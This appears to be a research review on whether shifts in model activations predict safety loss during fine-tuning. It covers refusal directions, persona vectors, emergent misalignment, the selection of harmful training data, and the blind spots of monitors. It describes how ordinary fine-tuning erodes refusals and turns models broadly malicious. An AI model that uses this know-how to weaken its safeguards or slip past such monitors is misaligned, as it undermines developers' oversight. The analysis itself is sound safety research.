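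Hossain and colleagues attribute WildGuard's lost refusals to a change in how the model turns its activations into a decision. That is possible, but they took their measurements at the end of the network, where little computation remains.

They also fine-tuned each model with a penalty on movement within the safety subspace, which makes six fine-tuned models in all. Across the six, the rank correlation with the change in refusal rate is 0.33 for CKA and about zero for safety drift. CKA's small advantage comes entirely from Granite Guardian's score of 0.00, and without that model CKA's correlation is $-0.22$. The distance between the groups, as a share of its original value, had the highest correlation, at 0.83 across all six models and 0.70 without Granite Guardian. This measure deserves a test on more models.

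Granite Guardian scored 0.00 on four measures after ordinary fine-tuning: CKA, the Fisher score, the distance between groups, and the cosine similarity between old and new activations. This may be a numerical failure rather than a collapse of its representations. If an error had replaced the new activations with zeros, all four measures would be zero, assuming the code treats zero divided by zero as zero. Safety drift would then equal the average length of the original activations within the subspace, which is consistent with its value of 48.6. The training was also mild, with about 190 small updates, and the same recipe left the other two models with a CKA of 0.83. Repeating the run at higher numerical precision would help determine which occurred.

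The refusal rates are weak evidence too, because they come from a keyword search of the answers to 20 prompts. LlamaGuard's rise from 5 to 15 percent is a difference of two answers. Before any fine-tuning, 90 percent of its answers counted as neither refusing nor complying, probably because LlamaGuard is meant to label requests "safe" or "unsafe", not decline them, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of how well it works. The CKA score came from only 64 prompts, some of them repeats, which tends to raise the score.

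The study's best evidence against displacement as a measure of safety is a broader test of WildGuard on four collections of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 9.2 to 17.1 percent, while fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it to 3.6 percent. Yet the two fine-tuned models had almost the same safety drift (17.21 and 17.17) and similar CKA (0.83 and 0.86). No measure of similarity to the original could have shown that the penalized model was safer than the original.

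The paper also gives inconsistent figures for that model. In the results table, the distance between its groups is smaller than in the original WildGuard (8.6 against 11.0), but in the text, it increases from 37.1 to 62.7.

A more basic limitation of safety drift is that it is a length and has no sign, so its value is the same whether harmful prompts move toward refusal or away from it. Measuring movement along a single direction keeps the sign.

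### The refusal direction

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing this direction from the activations of 13 models nearly eliminated their refusals, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed the direction during instruction tuning and found that it rotated substantially in all three models tested, mostly early in training. The paper speculates that this rotation may explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals.

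In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row (programming, summaries in German and science questions), in all six possible orders. The attack success rate ended above its original level in all 12 sequences. On average, it rose from 52.1 to 68.7 percent in Mistral and from 5.8 to 33.5 percent in Llama. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent, depending on the order of the tasks.

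They then mixed 500 safety examples into the training data for each task. In one version, the model learned to imitate responses that refused the harmful requests and helped with the harmless ones. In another, it learned to match the base model's logits on the same examples. A third version combined the two. The table gives averages over three task orders and includes the cosine similarity between each final model's refusal direction and the base model's.

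| Training | Mistral, cosine | Mistral, attack success | Llama, cosine | Llama, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and example responses | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Tasks and base logits | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks, responses and logits | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone produced the most harmful model and training with example responses produced the least harmful, although both rotated the direction by almost the same amount. Behavior can also change when the rotation is small. The last version kept a cosine of 0.960 while its attack success rate fell by 45 points.

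Developers want a low attack success rate, but they also want the model to answer harmless requests. Training on example responses raised Mistral's refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming from 13 to 66 percent. The cosine didn't distinguish this side effect from the others, because it measures only how far the direction has rotated.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether refusals still depended on the direction. In the base Llama model, removing the direction eliminated 69 percent of refusals on a separate set of 60 harmful prompts. In the model trained on example responses, removing the direction recomputed for that model eliminated only 6 percent. That model refused nearly all harmful prompts, but mostly by some other means, which a monitor that tracked only this direction would miss.

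However, activations can move along the refusal direction without rotating it. If an update pushed every activation the same distance along that direction, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts would stay the same and the cosine would remain 1. The study is strong evidence against using rotation as a safety score, but it leaves open whether movement along the original direction would predict safety loss better.

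### Trait directions

Researchers have built similar directions for personality traits, such as flattering users or wishing people harm. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call them persona vectors, in a paper of that name. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used the same kind of procedure for 53 traits. It prompts a model with instructions to show a trait, and then with instructions to avoid it. For each response $x$, let $h(x)$ be the average activation over the response's tokens at one layer. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets of responses:

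$$v = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D^+} h(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D^-} h(x),$$

where the responses in $D^+$ show the trait and those in $D^-$ do not. To measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model along the trait, take the average activation shift $\bar\delta$ and calculate

$$s = \frac{\bar\delta\cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

A positive $s$ means movement toward the trait, and a negative $s$ means movement away from it. The magnitude of $s$ is at most the length of the centroid shift, $\|\bar\delta\|$.

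Chen and colleagues reported that a model's shift along a trait's direction during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much more it expressed the trait afterward. This doesn't establish that shift along the direction predicts harm better than total shift does, because training on worse data could increase both. The most useful updates to compare are those with a large total shift but little harm, or the reverse.

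In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a case where the total shift in a model's activations ranked two training methods wrongly by harm, but the shift along a chosen direction ranked them correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code, which can also make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. After LoRA training, 3.4 percent of its answers to such questions were coherent and malicious, compared with 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning on the same data. Full fine-tuning moved the activations about twice as far overall, but it moved them away from a direction associated with malicious answers, while LoRA moved them toward it.

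The shift was only slightly aligned with the direction. The highest cosine between them was 0.17, for the smallest LoRA correction, and the cosine for full fine-tuning was $-0.10$. Even at 0.17, only about 3 percent of the shift's squared length lay along the direction, which helps explain why total shift was a poor guide.

The sign of the shift also depended on the comparison prompts. On a second set of prompts, both methods moved the model away from the malicious direction, though full fine-tuning still moved it further. A rule that treats any positive shift as dangerous would therefore have produced different results on the two sets.

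A trait direction can also reveal a change that isn't visible in the training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gave one model a trait through its instructions, had it write number sequences, and trained a second model on them. The second model's activation shift became steadily more aligned with the first model's trait direction. In a control model trained on numbers written without the trait, the similarity stayed near 0.1. This supports using the direction as a detector, with the control's similarity rather than zero as the baseline.

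### What all fine-tuning has in common

The baseline can be far from zero because fine-tuning for different purposes moves activations in partly similar ways. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait, and measured the average shift in activations on 50 neutral prompts. One shared direction accounted for about half the length of each shift. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarity, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84.

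If that shared direction is even slightly aligned with a trait vector, every fine-tuned model will appear to have gained the trait. A simple remedy is to fine-tune a control model on a neutral dataset of similar size and subtract its shift from that of the model being tested.

Even after Hunter and colleagues subtracted the shared part, models trained on traits that tend to be opposites in behavior did not shift in opposite directions any more than random pairs did. They compared the shifts with one another and not with persona vectors, so this result does not refute the method of Chen and colleagues, but it is a reason to test a direction on models with known behavior before relying on it.

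### Interventions on a direction

If movement along a direction causes the harm, blocking that movement during training should prevent it. Nadaf (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf gave the original model the same responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in activations came only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf then compared these differences across four subjects and found a small set of shared directions.

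Ordinary fine-tuning on narrow harmful data made 27.7 percent of the model's answers broadly malicious. Removing the chosen directions from the activations throughout training reduced this to 0 percent, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. This is much stronger evidence that those directions matter than a correlation would be, though it comes from a single model. The intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so it was less selective than a developer would want.

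Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the malicious direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the share of malicious answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 24 to 50 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering along random directions did not have this effect. A plausible explanation is that training compensates for the steering and the compensation remains when the steering stops. Chen and colleagues use this effect in reverse by steering toward an unwanted trait during training, so that the model needs to change less in that direction to fit the data.

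These experiments show that a direction can be causally important even when simple rules about it, such as "less movement is safer", fail. The models were trained on harmful data, so the results don't establish that the same directions explain why harmless training weakens refusals.

### Predicting which training examples do harm

A developer can also use a direction before training starts, to find the examples most likely to weaken refusals. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, do this in two steps:

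1. They scale each layer's weights up and down by 10 or 20 percent and count how many borderline requests the model refuses. They choose the layer with the greatest effect on refusals, which is layer 13 in Llama 3 and layer 18 in Qwen2.5.
2. They calculate two average activations at that layer, one for harmful requests with harmful answers and one for the same requests with refusals. A training example's score is its cosine similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second.

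To test the scores, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 3.5 to 39 percent. With 1,000 random examples it rose to 18.5 percent, and with the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones it fell to 0. All three sets were the same size, so the direction did help identify which harmless examples were risky.

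The choice of layer also mattered. When Li and colleagues repeated the selection for Llama 3 with each layer from 11 to 31, layer 13 yielded the most damaging examples. On Dolly, another collection of instructions, a method based on gradients selected more damaging examples for Llama 3 than theirs did on two of three safety tests. Their claim that their method is the most effective for every model is therefore not quite right.

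Filtering out the riskiest examples helped less than those results might suggest. Compared with a random selection, it lowered the attack success rate after programming training by 4 to 6 percentage points in three models. After math training, it lowered the rate by less than one point in the two Llama models.

The method measures the base model's activations on the training data, so it doesn't test whether the shift after training predicts harm. But it lets a developer act on the result before training the model.

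### Constraining activations and weights together

In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Peng, Zhang and colleagues argue that limiting changes to either activations or weights alone cannot protect safety. A layer's output can change because its input or its weights have changed, and they reason that constraining one leaves the other free to change. The argument works well against constraining activations alone, because a penalty on activation changes for one set of prompts still allows weight changes that alter outputs on other prompts. It is weaker against constraining weights alone, because a layer's input for a given prompt changes only if training has changed an earlier layer's weights. A strict enough limit on all the weights would therefore also limit changes to the inputs.

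The method penalizes changes in internal features that are active when the model refuses harmful prompts, and it blocks weight changes that would alter certain layers' outputs on those prompts. After fine-tuning with this method on three ordinary tasks, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 9.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 66.0 percent after standard training and 17.6 percent with the best rival method. Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as after standard training.

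Each constraint also protected the models substantially on its own, and combining them worked best in all four models. This supports paying attention to safety-related features during training. But Peng and colleagues compared the two constraints with each other, not with a penalty on the same number of unrelated features, so part of the benefit could come from restricting the model in general. The experiment tests prevention, so it does not show that the size of the change in those features would predict harm in an unprotected model.

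Even along a well-chosen direction, little movement early in training may not mean that safety will last. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can begin with almost no movement along a small set of weight directions to which safety is especially sensitive, and still curve toward them. Under their assumptions, early movement along these directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If both grew at exactly those rates, doubling the training time would multiply the movement by 4 and the loss by 16. The theory concerns weights, but it is a reason to repeat activation measurements during training rather than extrapolate from the first few steps.

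### The price of choosing a direction

Shift along a well-chosen direction is probably a better warning of safety loss than total shift. It shows which way the model moved, it excludes most of the movement that any fine-tuning causes, and it ranked LoRA and full fine-tuning correctly where total shift did not. But that ranking involves only one model family and very low rates of harm. A convincing test would need dozens of updates made with the same training recipe.

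The drawback is that someone must know which harm to look for. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. On prompts meant to provoke unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of answers that cited a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 67 to 96 percent. A refusal direction built from general harmful requests could easily miss the change on lending prompts.

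A large library of directions would help. Each of the 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* required a description and 40 prompts to bring it out, but a developer can reuse those materials for other models. The library would still cover only the harms someone thought to include, so a lender would have to add unfair lending.

Researchers can also look at which internal features changed most and then interpret them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) did this with four models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. Only 7 to 27 percent of features shifted, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation grew stronger, while those for refusal and empathy grew weaker. This pattern was easier to interpret because the researchers already knew the models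 were malicious. As with MNEME, a developer would still have to test the model's behavior to learn whether an unexpected change does harm.
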